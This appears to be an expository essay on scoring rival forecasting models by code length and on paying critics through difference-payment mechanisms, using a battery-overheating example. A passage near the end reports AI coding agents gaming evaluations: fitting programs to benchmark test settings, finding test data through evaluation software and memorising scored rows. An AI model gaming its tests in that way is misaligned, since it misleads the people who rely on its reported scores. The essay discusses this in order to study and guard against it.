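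Codes can also be converted into probabilities. If a code gives each possible record a message of length L, then by the Kraft inequality the values of 2^−L add up to at most 1 (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). These values can therefore serve as probabilities, and a code that shortens some messages must lengthen others. Saving 11.3 bits over A's code is the same evidence against A as turning $1 into $2,550 in the betting test.

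All this assumes that the receiver knows B. If the critic took the numbers 0.06 and 0.01 from the record, the sender has to convey them too, and can do so in several ways.

### Three ways to pay for unknown numbers

In the **two-part code**, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the sender transmits the model's numbers first and then the record. An estimate from n observations is accurate only to about 1/√n, so stating it more precisely hardly improves the fit. Each number therefore adds about half the natural logarithm of n to the message, or 3.5 nats for 1,000 hours. B has two adjustable numbers to A's one, so its lead falls from 7.8 nats to 4.4.

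The same complexity penalty is enough to reject the Tuesday model. It led A by 2.0 nats on the first 700 hours, but the penalty for its extra number is 3.3 nats.

If A's builders had fixed 0.02 in advance and the critic had fixed nothing, B would be penalized for both numbers and lead by only 0.9. If both sides had fixed their numbers in advance, neither would be penalized. The half-logarithm rule also leaves out a constant, and it holds only for well-behaved models with few parameters, whose best-fitting values are not near the edges of their range.

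The **normalised maximum likelihood code** measures a model's flexibility directly. For every record that could have occurred, the judge fits the model to that record and finds the probability the fitted model gives it. If the model has anything to adjust, these probabilities add up to more than 1, because it is refitted to each record. The judge divides them by their sum to get a proper probability distribution, and the logarithm of the sum is the charge. For 1,000 hours, the sum is about 40 for a model with one adjustable chance and about 664 for a model with separate chances in hot and cool hours. For a model with nothing to adjust, the sum is exactly 1, so the charge is zero.

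This charge depends on the range of values the parameters can take as well as on how many parameters there are. The chance in hot hours accounts for 2.9 nats of B's charge, but would account for only 1.1 if the critic had committed beforehand to a value between 0.02 and 0.10.

This code has the smallest worst-case excess length over the best-fitting version of the model. But the sum is infinite for many models of unbounded quantities, unless the judge favours some parameter values over others. The judge also has to know the length of the record in advance. Grünwald and Roos show that two quiet periods in a row have probability 0.4 if the record stops there and 0.397 if it runs for one more period.

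With the **prequential code**, the sender and receiver start with the same default forecast and refit the model after each hour, so the fitted numbers never have to be sent. Not knowing those numbers at the start makes the early forecasts poor, which lengthens the message. After k events in n hours, a standard forecast for the probability of an event in the next hour is (k + ½)/(n + 1). The plain frequency k/n doesn't work because it gives the first event a probability of zero.

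| Code | Charge for one adjustable chance | Charge for two | B's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, half-logarithm rule | 3.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 3.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Prequential | 3.7 | 6.5 | 5.1 |

The codes agree closely here, but they can give different lengths when the model is wrong. Suppose a model of daily event counts assumes that events are independent, but every overheating episode produces three log entries. The variance of the counts is then three times what the model allows. According to a formula that Grünwald and Roos report, the expected extra length that the prequential code needs for the event rate also triples.

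### Paying for the search

The receiver also needs to know which variable the critic chose. Grünwald and Roos give a simple code that states how many of the m available variables the model uses and then which ones. If the log has 24 columns, specifying temperature takes ln 24, or 3.2 nats, and B's lead under the two-part code falls to 1.2 nats. If the critic also tried 20 dividing lines between "hot" and "cool" and kept the best, specifying that line takes another 3.0 nats, and B loses. These added nats are the coding counterpart of CriticAL's correction for the number of statistics it tried.

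Counting description length also eliminates the 98-nat lead over A that the list of 20 overheating hours had in the previous section. The sender must specify how many hours are on the list (6.9 nats) and which hours they are (95.6 nats). This adds 102.5 nats, so the list ends up 4.5 nats worse than A.

A judge can give temperature a short code without believing that temperature matters. Grünwald and Roos treat such choices as pragmatic. In their view, a judge may give short codes to simple models in the hope that they will predict well enough, while expecting a larger model to outperform them eventually.

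### A dispute about abstraction

A merges hot and cool hours, and the critic wants to split them. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of choice into a code length. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its history of observations, actions and rewards soon becomes too long to use directly, so a map Φ sorts histories into a few states, and the agent treats all histories in a state alike. The cost of a map is

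Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

where CL means code length. The first two terms use the observed frequencies for each state and action, and add a half-logarithm charge for each frequency. With a single state, the states cost nothing but the rewards are hard to predict. If every history is its own state, nothing ever repeats and the agent can't learn. The last term is a penalty on complicated maps. Hutter points out that a receiver could decode the message without it, so the total is not a standard description length.

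In his worked example, the observations are coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one. By his formulas, the description length over 1,000 flips is about 2,015 bits for a map that keeps no flips, 1,096 for one that keeps both, and 2,036 for one that keeps only the latest. Keeping only the latest flip is worse than keeping none. It saves 1,000 bits on the rewards but adds 1,000 for coding the flips.

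The same penalty would rule out B. If overheating takes the place of the reward, and hot and cool spells last as long as assumed earlier, coding the temperature takes about 160 nats over 1,000 hours, about twenty times what B saves. Hutter saw this problem and called such states "spurious". His improved criterion averages over all possible sequences of states and codes only the rewards. But it predicts the rewards without using the observations, so at the battery store it would resemble the hidden-state rival, which gains less than a tenth of what B gains.

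If temperature is an input, as in the contest, Hutter's penalty for splitting one state into two is ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 800 − ½ ln 1,000, or 2.5 nats, and B still leads by 5.3. Penalizing the states makes more sense when the verifier must look a whole day ahead, because the world model then has to forecast the weather too.

Hutter deliberately leaves observations and actions out of the code length. This lets an agent with a camera ignore most of what it sees, but it also leaves out any harm that doesn't affect the reward. If the reward were the store's trading income, the map with the shortest code might well treat hot and cool hours as the same state. The judge therefore has to include overheating among the outcomes to be coded.

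A critic can also win by removing distinctions. Suppose the incumbent has ten temperature bands of 100 hours each, and only the two hottest differ from the rest. Merging the ten bands into "hot" and "cool" reduces the complexity penalty by about 17 nats and worsens the fit by about 5.

### When the coarser model is the better choice

Merging can help even when the states really do differ. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how much an agent loses by planning with an abstract model estimated from limited data:

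loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The approximation error measures how much the true states differ from the average of the group they are merged into, and more data does not reduce it. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited combination of state and action. A finer abstraction lowers the approximation error, but it spreads the same data over more states, which raises the estimation error.

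Suppose that at the battery store only the next hour counts, and the log has as many hours of running the store as of leaving it idle. At 95% confidence, the bound favours separate hot and cool states only after about 2,700 hours of each. MDL would favour the split, on average, within about 400 hours. The bound takes longer because it has to hold for any rewards within fixed limits, whereas the code length reflects how rare overheating is. I would not use the bound to decide when to switch, but the trade-off it describes is real.

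Jiang and colleagues also give a test for choosing between two abstractions when one refines the other. It picks the finer one only if the two disagree by more than twice the finer one's estimation error. The resulting guarantee is nearly as good as if the quality of both abstractions had been known. Because the estimation error shrinks as the log grows, the preferred abstraction can change, and a critic's model that loses after 300 hours may need to be tested again after 3,000.

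They also explain why a second dataset doesn't easily show the judge which of the resulting policies is better. If the actions in the log were chosen at random from two options, only 1 in 1,024 ten-step sequences will match what a given policy would have done. The judge could instead estimate a model from the second dataset, but that model needs its own abstraction. The contest avoids this difficulty by scoring forecasts of what followed the actions in the log.

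### What counts as free

So far the charges have covered a few numbers and the choice of a variable. Charging for a whole program is harder, because its length depends on the language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the classic result that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the data, so it hardly matters for a huge dataset. But it can be large, and the dispute at the battery store is over only 11.3 bits. Plain program text takes 8 bits per character, so B's whole advantage would cover only one character.

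A critic can also exploit a description-length penalty by moving the rival's complexity into code or parameters that the penalty doesn't count. A one-line rival model might call a library function that contains a thousand lines of battery chemistry, or send the sensor readings to a pretrained neural network with billions of parameters.

A sensible rule is to count only what could have been fitted to the log. A library published before the log's first hour can't contain the log's chance details, so its contents can be left out of both sides' description lengths. The critic's choice from the library should still count. Picking one function out of 10,000 adds 9.2 nats, which is more than B saves. A network trained after the log became public may have memorised the incidents, and counting the rival's own lines of code would not reveal that.

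### Neural networks

Two-part codes give absurd results for neural networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of 50,000 small photographs, each in one of ten classes, to someone who already has the pictures.

| Code | Length | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166 kilobits | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | Over 428 megabits | 92.9% |
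| Prequential | 45.3 kilobits | 93.3% |

The two-part code makes an accurate network look about 2,500 times worse than guessing. The prequential code avoids sending the parameters, because the receiver can train the same network on the labels received so far. It also doesn't reward memorisation, because learning random labels perfectly doesn't help a network predict the next one.

Prequential codes penalise models that learn slowly at first. One network predicted better than guessing after 1,000 pictures, but took 5,000 to make up for its early mistakes. One remedy is to begin with a simple model and switch to the larger one when it becomes better, which makes the code slightly longer because it must record when the switch happens.

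Blier and Ollivier interpreted the prequential total, minus the trained network's own loss on the same data, as the information in the network's parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on the parameters' description length, relative to the parameters the training algorithm tends to produce. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) likewise treats the network's architecture, training method and starting values as prior knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also defines a dataset's information content relative to a learning algorithm. If the starting values come from a pretrained network, the prequential code therefore doesn't charge for anything that network had already learned, so the loophole remains even though the code fixes the absurd charge.

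### Short programs that take too long to run

Ordinary description length also ignores running time. A program that simulates every battery cell from the laws of physics might be fairly short but take a year to forecast the next hour. Finzi and colleagues instead look for the shortest description that an observer with limited computing power can use. They call the information in the resulting model "epiplexity" and separate it from what still looks random to that observer.

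Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but one with less can predict better by learning about the larger patterns that move across the grid, which takes a longer program. A useful abstraction can therefore make a model longer, and a judge who counted only length would penalise the model for including it. Comparing only programs that produce each forecast within a time limit would remove the advantage of short programs that take too long to run. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training curves or by comparing a teacher network with its student, but they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

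### When code length and a held-out test disagree

Some disagreement between MDL and cross-validation is unavoidable. According to Grünwald and Roos, standard MDL methods eventually find the smallest true model but predict slightly less well before then, while leave-one-out cross-validation tends to predict better but may keep choosing a model that is too large. No method can fully achieve both the best predictions and reliable selection of the true model, though switching between models comes close.

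The wind model from earlier, with chances of 0.021 and 0.019, should predict better than a constant chance once it is fitted to about 20,000 hours of data (just over two years), but MDL would need more than 20 years of data to prefer it. A held-out test would need even longer to confirm such a small advantage, so the operator can ignore this disagreement.

A more important case is a huge rival that loses on length but clearly wins on new data. If the critic froze it before those data existed, the judge should trust the held-out test, whose result doesn't depend on a choice of language or library. The judge should also trust that test when a rival wins on code length over the old record but clearly loses on new data, perhaps because conditions have changed or the critic hid some of the rival's complexity.

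A narrow failure on a short test is weaker evidence against the rival, because even the true model B usually fails with only 300 held-out hours. Code length can use all 20 events in the full record, so a shorter code length for the rival is a good reason to extend the test. Code length is also the better guide when the critic has already searched the whole log, leaving no clean test data, provided the judge adds a penalty for that search.

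## Paying for the improvement

The operator can turn the judge's scores into money with a difference payment, which gives the critic a fixed amount for each nat by which the rival beats the incumbent on the held-out data. At $100 a nat, B's author can expect $784 over 1,000 hours, with a standard error of about $430. The payment can be negative. In a cool hour, the author earns $1 if nothing happens and owes $69 if a battery overheats.

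### The Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism

Abernethy and Frongillo (2018), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, build a contest around such payments. Their Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, which dates from 2011, lets many people improve one model in turn:

1. The operator posts a starting model.
2. A critic proposes a replacement and puts down a deposit.
3. The operator posts the replacement, which the next critic can replace in turn.
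4. After a set number of rounds, the operator closes the contest and reveals the test data.
5. Each critic gets the deposit back, plus the loss of the model they replaced, minus the loss of their own.

The posted model is only the one the next critic has to beat. The verifier can keep using A until the test data arrive.

Write L(w; X) for the loss of model w on test data X, which here is minus its log score, times $100. A critic who replaces w with w′ makes a profit of

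L(w; X) − L(w′; X)

A critic who knows the true distribution of X expects a profit of E[L(w; X)] − E[L(w′; X)]. Someone else chose w, so the critic can't affect the first term. The most profitable w′ is therefore the model with the lowest expected loss, which under the log score is the true model.

The total bill is just as easy to work out. If critics replace w₀ with w₁, then w₁ with w₂, and so on up to w_T, their profits add up to

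[L(w₀; X) − L(w₁; X)] + [L(w₁; X) − L(w₂; X)] + … + [L(w_{T−1}; X) − L(w_T; X)] = L(w₀; X) − L(w_T; X)

Each intermediate model's loss is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the operator pays only for the overall improvement. For example, a first critic might submit the exaggerated rival from earlier, with a chance of 0.10 in hot hours, and expect $580. A second critic who corrects this to 0.06 can expect the other $204. Abernethy and Frongillo define models as points in a convex set, such as the weights in a regression, but the calculation requires only a loss for each model, so it also works for programs.

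The proof about the best submission assumes that critics care only about their average profit. A cautious critic might prefer to submit an equal blend of A and B, which lowers the expected payment to $617 and its standard error to about $255. The next critic can then earn the remaining $167 by submitting B.

### Deposits

A critic who could avoid paying for losses could easily cheat by opening two accounts, using the first to replace A with a model that always forecasts 0.5 and the second to restore A. In every quiet hour, the first account would owe $67 and the second would earn $67. Over 1,000 hours with 20 overheating events, the second account would make about $59,500. If the first account never paid, the critic would keep all of that money without having improved anything.

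Abernethy and Frongillo therefore require a deposit large enough to cover the worst possible loss. For the log score, this loss is the rate times the largest value of ln(old probability / new probability) over all outcomes. For B, the worst outcome is overheating in every cool hour and in no hot hour. B's author would then lose about $56,000, and few people would deposit that much to earn $784.

Settling the bets more often greatly reduces the deposit that B's author needs. Abernethy and Frongillo sketch a version with small payouts at regular intervals, which is possible whenever the score is a sum over separate predictions. If the judge settles every hour, B's author needs only $69 to cover the next hour, plus a reserve for a run of losses. By Ville's inequality, if B is true, there is at most a 5% chance that its author is ever $300 down. A deposit of about $370 would therefore usually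 be enough, provided that the bet ends when the money runs out.

Even so, some people who know about batteries don't have $370 to risk. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving the first few participants vouchers to use as deposits. But a critic with several accounts could use the vouchers to cover losses and keep the gains, so the operator should check each person's identity and give them only one voucher.

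### A market in probabilities

The payment rule comes from the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rules. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) explains that such a market keeps a current probability for each outcome, which any trader may change. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probabilities minus the score of the old ones. In the logarithmic version, someone who changes an outcome's probability from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if that outcome happens. The payment at the battery store uses this formula with b set to $100.

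Many prediction markets instead sell shares that pay $1 if a given outcome happens. Chen and Vaughan show that the two kinds of market are equivalent for a wide class of scoring rules. Shares have the advantage that a trader can resell them before the outcome. A critic in the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism may not be able to undo a change, because someone else may have replaced the model in the meantime.

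If a logarithmic market with N outcomes starts from equal probabilities, its operator can lose at most b ln N, which is $69 for a single hour that starts at 50–50. Starting from A, the operator can lose up to $391 in an hour, if a battery overheats and the last critic was certain that it would. If this happened every hour for 1,000 hours, the bill would be $391,000. Abernethy and Frongillo point out that an operator with a fixed budget can scale the payments down until the worst case fits. But guaranteeing a limit of $5,000 would reduce the payment to $1.28 a nat, and B's author could then expect only about $10. It is probably better to budget for likely improvements and accept a small risk of a larger bill.

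The rate should also reflect what the improvement is worth. Abernethy and Frongillo give the example of a firm that pays $1 for every bit of data it stores and asks outsiders for a better code. If the firm pays them $1 for each bit they save, its expected total cost is the same whatever they submit, and critics who make the code worse pay for the extra storage. If the firm pays less than $1 per bit, it keeps part of the saving.

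The value of a nat at the battery store depends on the decisions that the model affects. At the costs assumed earlier ($100 for overheating, $3 for an idle hour), using B instead of A saves 60 cents an hour. These savings would cover the $784 reward for B's author in about 1,300 hours, or eight weeks.

### Why not offer a prize?

A fixed prize is simpler and more familiar. In 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered $1,000,000 to the first team to improve the company's predictions of users' ratings by 10%. Abernethy and Frongillo objected that a 9.9% improvement earned nothing and a 20% improvement earned no more than a 10% one. Second place paid nothing, so new teams had little reason to start once others were ahead. Competitors also had a strong reason to keep their methods secret, and the losers' work was wasted.

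They also complained that the winner had to reveal their method, which kept out anyone with proprietary software. Their own mechanism makes critics reveal their changes too, and so does the battery contest, because the verifier needs to see the model, so critics who won't disclose their methods can't take part no matter how the operator pays.

Organisers still have good reasons to like prizes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, mention that a large prize attracts publicity and that a single payment is easier to administer. At the battery store, a prize of about $1,840 for passing the two-standard-error test would give B's author the same expected income as a payment of $100 a nat, but it would change what the author wants to submit.

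The table compares three submissions over 1,000 hours if B is true. The third is the blend that exploited the standard-error test earlier.

| Submission | Expected payment at $100 a nat | Chance of any lead over A | Chance of a lead above 15 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $784 | 97% | 5% |
| Exaggerated rival (0.10 in hot hours) | $580 | 84% | 7% |
| Blend of 99% A and 1% B | $20 | Over 99.9% | 0% |

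If the prize goes to any rival with a lead, the nearly worthless blend is the most profitable choice for the critic. If the prize requires a lead of more than 15 nats, the exaggerated rival is the most profitable of the three. B is the most profitable only under the difference payment.

The literature on forecasting competitions describes both distortions. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and a competitor will report 0.9. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises their chance of winning to 80%, because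 they then win if the event happens.

This happens in real contests too. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Blending is attractive to a forecaster who is well ahead. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to the widely held belief that forecasters would become honest if a contest had enough events. In one version, a single forecaster knows that the right answer is 0.9 for every event, while the others know nothing and say 0.5. With 32 events or more, the informed forecaster does better to say 0.7 than anything close to 0.9. Saying 0.7 lowers the forecaster's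 expected score but also lowers the chance of losing to an uninformed rival. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both think they might win and neither can guess the other's report very well.

Prizes work even worse when several critics have the same good idea. Suppose ten critics all know that B is right and the best score takes the whole prize. If all ten submit B, each has a 10% chance of winning. But if one critic changes B's 0.06 to 0.07, that critic has about a 42% chance of winning outright, which happens if there are at least 13 overheating events in the 200 hot hours. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this outflanking in *WOMAC* and trace it to noise in the outcomes. Under a difference payment, the same change would reduce the critic's payment by about $16 on average.

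### Honest ways to pick a winner

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks a single winner without chance, it cannot always make honesty the only best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with their score. For many independent events, they hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

The lotteries add noise to an already noisy result. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, with n forecasters the many-event version needs a number of events proportional to n log n to find the best forecaster, while the ordinary contest would need only a number proportional to log n if everyone were honest. They know of no meaningful competition that has used the many-event version.

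Their own proposal, WOMAC, instead scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted to fit the outcomes. This reduces the effect of luck when there are many good forecasters. But it could be a bad way to find a wrong abstraction. If every other model leaves out the temperature, their combined forecast will be about 0.02 in every hour, and B will lose points for predicting 0.06 in hot hours.

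### Splitting one improvement into many

Another weakness of a fixed prize for each win is that a critic can win several times with one idea. The critic who proposes B could first submit a model one-tenth of the way from A to B, then a model two-tenths of the way, and so on up to B itself. Each of the ten models beats the one before it on the record with 12 events in hot hours and 8 in cool ones. If every win earns $1,000, the critic collects $10,000 instead of $1,000.

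A minimum lead would limit this but not prevent it. If each win required a lead of at least 2 nats, the critic could still split B's 7.8 nats into three wins. Under difference payments, the critic receives $784 in total for the improvement, however many steps it is split into.

### Flaws planted on purpose

Deposits stop critics from profiting by damaging the model and then repairing it, but nobody put down a deposit on the starting model. The total payment is L(w₀; X) − L(w_T; X), which is larger when the starting model w₀ is worse. Suppose A's builders already knew that temperature matters. If they had built B from the start, there would have been no payment to collect, but they could instead leave temperature out and tell a friend, who would submit B and share the $784 with them.

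The operator can remove this incentive by treating the builders as the first critics in the sequence. Someone independent sets a crude baseline, such as a constant chance of 0.03 taken from other battery stores, and the builders earn whatever they improve on it:

| | Builders earn | Friend earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders submit A, friend submits B | $194 | $784 | $979 |
| Builders submit B | $979 | $0 | $979 |

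(The first row is a dollar short because of rounding.) The total is the same because A cancels out of the sum. The builders and their friend now gain nothing by planting the flaw, and they risk a stranger finding it first and taking the $784. They must have no say in the baseline, though, or they could make that worse instead.

Another option is to make the builders pay. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a scheme in which each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. With only the builders and one critic, the builders lose whatever the critic gains. This would discourage planted flaws, but builders who must pay for every honest mistake may refuse the job or obstruct the critics. The scheme allows for subsidies to each participant, so the operator could pay the builders a fixed sum to offset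 the risk.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

A critic who has found an improvement may also do better by waiting to report it. Suppose hot weather and heavy load each occur in half of all hours, independently of each other. The chance of overheating is 0.05 when both occur and 0.01 otherwise, so the average is still 0.02. Over 1,000 hours, a model that uses only one of these variables beats A by 2.7 nats, and a model that uses both beats it by 6.4 nats.

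Alice has the temperature records and Bob has the load records. If Alice submits her model first, she can expect $267. Bob then adds load to her model and can expect $374. If Bob goes first, the amounts are reversed. Each therefore prefers to go second, and both may wait until just before the deadline.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, work out when this happens. Pieces of information are complements if each is worth more to someone who already has the other, as here, and substitutes if each is worth less, as with readings from two thermometers in the same place. Chen and Waggoner prove that in prediction markets, traders with substitutes rush to reveal what they know, while traders with complements delay as long as possible. The proofs require strict versions of these definitions and assume that traders can infer one another's information from their trades.

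They point out that Abernethy and Frongillo gave no results on how strategic participants would behave, and argue that their own theorems apply to the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism with small caveats. They also tried to design a scoring rule that turns any given information into substitutes, and found that this is impossible in general. The operator therefore can't rely on a better scoring rule to stop critics from waiting.

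If critics earn hourly payments only from the hour they submit, Alice loses about 27 cents for every hour she waits. That may not be enough, because over 1,000 hours she still gains by waiting if Bob submits within about the first 290. Allowing joint submissions seems more promising. Alice and Bob could submit the full model immediately and share $641, although they would have to find each other and agree on the split.

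### True criticisms that nobody submits

If B takes two days to build and test, and the critic's time is worth $500 a day, the critic won't build it for an expected $784. The operator then keeps losing 60 cents an hour. A higher rate would help, but there are also ways to make a criticism cheaper to submit.

Difference payments already help with this, because they reward small changes. A critic can copy the incumbent's program and change only the part they object to, so the judge still receives a complete model without the critic having to write one from scratch. B needs only one new condition in A's code. A wrong abstraction that runs through thousands of lines would be much harder to fix this way.

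People who can't program could sell what they know instead. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy) extends the same kind of payment to people who hold only data points. They have a reason to take part if they believe their data are representative or will improve predictions on a test set. The battery store's technician could sell a notebook of summer temperatures, or give the idea to someone with an AI system that writes models, in return for a share. A 30% share would be worth about $235.

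None of this helps much with very rare events. Suppose the true rate is one fire in ten years, and the incumbent understates that rate tenfold. A critic who submits the correct rate can expect to earn about $1.60 over 1,000 hours, because a fire probably won't happen during the test. The operator could pay more for predictions about serious harm, but having an engineer inspect the batteries is probably simpler.

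## Winning by overfitting the test

The operator pays for a rival's score on the held-out test data but needs good forecasts of later hours. The score can overstate the quality of those forecasts for three reasons. A critic may have seen the test data beforehand, which statisticians call leakage. The judge may test so many rivals that one wins by luck. Or a critic may use the scores of earlier entries to work out what the test data contain.

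### Rivals that have seen the answers

Even a small leak is valuable when accidents are rare. Suppose there are 6 overheating events in the 300 held-out hours, and a critic knows when one of them happened. The critic copies A but raises the forecast for that hour from 0.02 to 0.95. This rival beats A by 3.9 nats, more than B's expected lead of 2.4, and earns $386 at $100 a nat. A critic who knew four of the six hours would barely pass the two-standard-error test.

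An AI critic can benefit from a leak without anyone intending to cheat. If a language model's training data include the store's incident reports, the model may choose a rule that happens to suit those weeks, and the judge probably couldn't tell by reading the program. The task description can also be a leak. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied search loops in which a language model writes programs and the highest-scoring programs are kept. It found that leading models fitted their programs to the benchmark's test settings, although nobody had prompted them to game the benchmark.

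Agents with tools may also find the test data themselves. *RoboPhD* (2026), which describes a system that improves AI agents through competition, reports one such case. It concludes that developers need to seal these agents off from the evaluation software because they can find unintended shortcuts through it.

Agents differ in how readily they overfit a test. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two leading coding agents the same unsupervised task, using recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its programs general even when this lowered its score. The other did anything that improved the score, including memorising the rows it was scored on. One paragraph telling the agents about a held-out split ended the literal memorisation. The winning program then did about ten times better than the incumbent on held-out data and replaced it in a working application.

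Warning the critic takes almost no effort, but it only works on critics who heed the warning. The judge can completely rule out leakage of past events only by testing the rival model on data created after the critic submitted it.

### The luckiest of a hundred

A rival can still win by luck on new data. One that predicts exactly as well as A on average has a 2.3% chance of leading A by more than two standard errors. If the judge tests 100 such rivals and their results are independent, the chance that at least one leads by that much is about 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

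To hold that chance to 5%, the judge can allow each rival only about a 0.05% chance of passing by luck, so a rival must lead by about 3.3 standard errors to pass. B's expected lead in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of hours. It is 1.8 after 1,000 hours and reaches 3.3 after about 3,300, when B has an even chance of passing. If the required lead were two standard errors, B would have an even chance after only about 1,200 hours.

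| Rivals tested | Chance that a worthless one passes a 2-standard-error bar | Bar that holds this chance to 5% | Hours for B to have an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6 | 820 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.6 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.9 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 4.4 | 5,900 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when there are few accidents. If the rivals are similar to one another, the chance of a false win is lower than the table shows, and the higher bar is stricter than necessary.

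The wait grows slowly with the number of rivals, which matters because AI critics can write thousands of them. If the judge scored 2,000 versions on the held-out data, about as many as ERA searched for each forecasting period, B would need about 5,000 hours. But a critic can try any number of versions on the first 700 hours of the log without lengthening the wait, if only the final version goes to the judge.

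Choosing the entry with the highest score works badly. Suppose B competes with 100 worthless rivals whose hourly scores vary as much as its own. After 1,000 hours, the luckiest of them leads A by an average of 10.8 nats, compared with 7.8 for B. B comes first only about 26% of the time, so an operator who pays only the winner will usually pay a worthless rival that got lucky. If every entry instead settles its own gains and losses, the worthless ones earn nothing on average.

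*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI systems. A few companies could test several versions privately and retract scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors above its true value. The versions presumably differed in quality, so picking the top scorer would also have partly selected for a better model.

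The betting test needs a smaller correction. If A is true, a critic who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-2,000 chance of ever reaching $2,000, so the chance that any of 100 critics gets there is at most 5%, even if their bets are related. B's author should reach $2,000 after about 970 hours, compared with 380 hours to reach $20. Reaching $2,000 would still show only that A is false.

### Working out the answers from the scores

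Critics can do much better than luck if the judge scores every entry on the same data and reports the result. Suppose the judge reports each rival's lead over A to the nearest 0.01 nats. A critic can then read the whole test without knowing anything about batteries:

1. The critic submits a copy of A, but with the forecast for the first held-out hour raised from 0.02 to 0.03.
2. If a battery overheated in that hour, the reported lead is 0.41 nats. If none did, it is −0.01.
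3. The critic does the same for each of the other 299 hours.
4. The critic submits a rival that is almost certain of overheating in the six hours when it happened and almost certain of none in the rest. This rival leads A by about 29 nats.

A more efficient version needs only 38 entries before the final one. The critic changes eight forecasts at once, by amounts chosen so that every combination of outcomes gives a different total.

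Coarser scores make this harder but leave other attacks open. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe one for contests like Kaggle's, where competitors predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Suppose each label is 0 or 1 and the score is the share of wrong answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that got at most half wrong, and takes a majority vote among them on each label.

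With 4,000 scored labels, the guesses that survive are right about 50.6% of the time on average. The vote adds up these small advantages, so with 1,000 sets of guesses it should be right on about 61% of the scored labels but only 50% of any others. The attack works even if the leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest percentage point.

Kaggle deals with overfitting by splitting the test data in two. One part is used for the public scores during the contest, and the other for the final ranking. This makes the final ranking much harder to overfit, but the public scores can still be misleading until the contest ends.

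### Limiting what the scores reveal

Statisticians have developed ways to reuse the same test data more safely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs a reusable holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can only reach the held-out data through an algorithm, Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's average error, it follows these rules:

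1. It calculates the average on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

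The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single observation. With n independent held-out observations, Thresholdout can accurately answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, however the analyst chooses them, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only about as fast as n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit and proposes an alternative that works for more kinds of hypotheses.

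Dwork and colleagues tested their method, Thresholdout, on 10,000 random variables that had no relation to the labels. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 observations. The analyst built a model from 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both sets. The model's accuracy was above 63% on an ordinary holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. When 20 of the variables did carry some information, the analyst could still find a good model.

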